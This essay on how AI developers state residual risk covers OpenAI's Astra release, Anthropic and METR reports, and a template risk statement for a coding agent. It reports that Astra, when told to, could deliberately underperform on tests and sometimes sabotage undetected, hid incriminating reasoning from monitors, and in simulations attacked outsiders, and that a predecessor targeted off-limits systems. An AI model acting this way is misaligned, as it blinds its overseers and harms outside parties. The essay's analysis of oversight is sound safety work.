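On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The statement covers harm by malicious users and by the model acting on its own. OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", a rating it had never given a model before.

OpenAI supports it with test results and describes the test conditions. In one set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a test based on the July incident, the predecessor targeted off-limits systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that these trials ran without its cyber safeguards and do not represent normal use. *Path to Astra* does not estimate how often severe harm might occur, name the person who accepted the risk,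 or give a date when the statement expires.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed what had become worse as well as what had improved. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carried out sabotage, without being detected. Customers need to know this because monitoring is one of the layers the claim depends on.

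On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra sometimes tried to attack outsiders, which shows why the caveat matters.

| | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
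| Property | No catastrophe from automated research | No catastrophe from intentional harm by a misaligned model | No severe harm from cyberattacks |
| System and conditions | Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models | Models in use by 15 July, including internal ones | Astra with its release safeguards |
| Known gaps | AI research stands in for every other field | Careless code and honest mistakes are outside the rating | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to |
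| Rating and confidence | "Very low", from a survey that could not separate 1% from 49% | "Low", raised because of uncertainty | Risk "sufficiently" minimised |
| Expiry | Replaced by the August report | Next report due by mid-February 2027 | No date given |

None of these headline ratings includes a probability. A developer could give a wide range for an event that has never happened, even if a precise number would be invented. If the people who chose "low" cannot say whether they mean nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000, readers ought to know that.

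### A template, filled in for the example agent

A usable statement has eight parts. The vague version below could describe the same agent as the full one.

| Part | Vague version | Statement for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is claimed, and for which version | "Our coding agent is secure." | Release 4.3, with rule file 17 and the December judging model, has a less than 1% chance of causing more than $1 million in losses by deleting or disclosing company data, if the assumptions below hold. It works in private repositories, without production passwords or text from outside the company. |
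| What was not tested | "We test extensively." | Attacks lasting more than two days, the accuracy of our human reviewers, and harm from faulty code that the agent writes and people later run. |
| Assumptions that would void the claim | "Under normal use." | Every route to company data is on our published list. The agent proposes at most 300 harmful actions in three months, and they resemble our 600 tests. One miss does not make another more likely. No miss costs more than $200,000, and only misses cause losses. |
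| Unresolved defeaters | "There are no known issues." | Someone with a stolen employee account could misuse the agent. They could delete the same data without it, so we have accepted this doubt. |
| Frequency and severity, with uncertainty | "Low." | At the limit of what our tests rule out, one or two harmful actions will get through in three months, each costing up to $200,000. We are at least 75% confident that all the assumptions hold. |
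| How we would notice and contain a failure | "We monitor around the clock." | Every night, a program that the agent cannot alter compares our data and network traffic with the agent's log. Any unexplained change stops the agent. We can restore our largest repository in five hours. We cannot recall disclosed data. |
| Who accepts the risk and who bears it | "We take full responsibility." | Our chief executive accepts it. The company pays for lost work. Customers whose records are in the repositories would also suffer from a disclosure, and we have told them so. |
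| Expiry and events that force a review | "We review our safeguards regularly." | 31 May, or earlier if we change the model, the rules, the tools or what the agent can read, if any layer stops running, or after three misses in a month or two of the same kind. |

The frequency row may surprise a customer who has read that the risk is low. If an agent makes 300 harmful proposals and each has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The same agent can therefore have a 78% chance of doing some harm and a 0.4% chance of causing more than $1 million in harm. A company that publishes only the smaller number will look dishonest after the first incident, even if its estimate was right.

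Noticing failures quickly also makes the claim depend less on the miss rate. The agent proposes three or four harmful actions on an average day. If every safeguard failed at once on such a day and the nightly check then stopped the agent, the loss would be at most $800,000. This limit is a good reason to spend money on detection, but it is only partly reassuring, because harmful proposals could come in a burst and the check might not recognise a disclosure that looks like ordinary traffic.

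### Expiry dates and triggers

Some published assessments state when their evidence ends. Anthropic (2025) finalised a pilot report on 26 October with an evidence cutoff of 20 August, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives a four-week assessment window. Readers can tell from these dates how old the evidence is, but not when to stop relying on it.

A fixed expiry date deals with slow changes that nobody notices, such as programmers gradually giving the agent harder work, and triggers deal with sudden ones. Anthropic's policy calls for an extra analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Both triggers depend on Anthropic's judgement of what is significant. A trigger that anyone can check, such as a new version number,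 is harder to overlook.

The example company's limit of three misses in a month is also easy to check. If the miss rate were 0.5%, the agent would average one miss every two months and would have three or more in a given month only about 1.4% of the time. Three misses in a month would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. Two misses of the same kind would cast doubt on the separate assumption that one miss does not make another more likely.

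The developer's own plans can also undermine a claim. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers noted that DeepMind was working to give its models some of the abilities that its safety argument relied on them lacking. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A statement of residual risk that relies on another claim should lapse when that claim no longer holds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the model's *System Card* (2026) based its risk assessment partly on Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated very low in alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company raised its overall misalignment rating to "low", which someone who read only the Opus 5 summary would not have known.

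The statement should also specify what happens when it expires. Anthropic's policy sets a schedule for new reports but does not make the old assessment lapse if the next report is late. The example company could adopt the rule in Barrett and colleagues' draft, under which an agent that has lost its validation may only propose changes until the company renews the validation.

### Developers who judge their own risk

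Singhal objects that AI developers set the thresholds, run the tests and decide which risks are tolerable, although the guide's definition of safety leaves that last decision to society. In his view, a developer that keeps a model within boundaries it chose has shown that the model is secure without showing that people are safe.

Developers can also change what they count as acceptable risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy specified the protections needed at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable, while the current one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Even if that is true, "acceptable" could then mean acceptable given what competitors are doing, and a statement of residual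 risk has to specify whether it does. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms. Thezvi expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, but thinks the purpose of a commitment is to bind them even if the model seems harmless.

Somebody has to judge the risk first, and developers know most about their systems. British employers judge their own risks too, but a court can overrule them. METR could only publish its disagreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use that right, and METR wants to remove such vetoes in future. Under the current policy, outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report both has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

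Self-assessment is easiest to defend when the company that accepts a risk also bears it. The example company may take risks with its own source code, but it has much less right to take them with customers' records. For those records, it should set the acceptable level of risk before it sees any test results, publish every later change to that level, and give an outsider enough access to disagree in public.

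### Disclosure that helps attackers

A security team might object that the template gives attackers a list of targets. Attackers who read it would learn what the company didn't test and that the data check runs only at night. People who want to evade Astra's monitors can likewise learn about them from OpenAI's disclosure.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of open design holds that protection should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works, only on secrets that are easy to change, such as passwords. The principle suits a sandbox or a rule layer better than a judging model, because nobody can fix a model's blind spots as quickly as they can change a password. The company should therefore publish the judging model's miss rate and the general kinds of action it missed, but keep the exact commands private.

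Waiting to disclose a gap until it has closed can also make the disclosure less useful to attackers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological weapons classifiers about four months after it had closed, when the information was of little use to an attacker but readers could still learn from it how long a safeguard could be off.

A company can also hide embarrassing facts by calling them sensitive, so someone outside has to see what it withheld. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose that each redaction exists and to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. When there is an outside review, the reviewers assess whether the redactions matter to their disagreements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The example company could get a similar statement from its reviewers. It should also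 keep the full version away from the agent, which might otherwise read about the gaps in its safeguards.

### Replacing "the residual risk is low"

The company can keep the word "low" if it states what the word is measured against:

> We estimate a less than 1% chance that release 4.3 of our coding agent will cause more than $1 million in losses by deleting or disclosing company data between 1 March and 31 May, if the assumptions in our published statement hold. We are at least 75% confident that they all do. We call this risk low because it is below the limit our board set before we began testing. Smaller losses are likely, as one or two harmful actions may get through, each costing up to $200,000. We considered further safeguards, and publish our reasons for thinking that their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. Our chief executive has accepted the remaining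 risk. Customers whose records are in our repositories share this risk, and may ask us to keep the agent away from those records. Outside reviewers have read everything we withheld from the public version and found nothing that would change these figures. We cannot estimate the risk from hazards that nobody has identified. This statement lapses on 31 May, or earlier if one of the listed events occurs. After that, the agent may only propose changes until we renew the statement.
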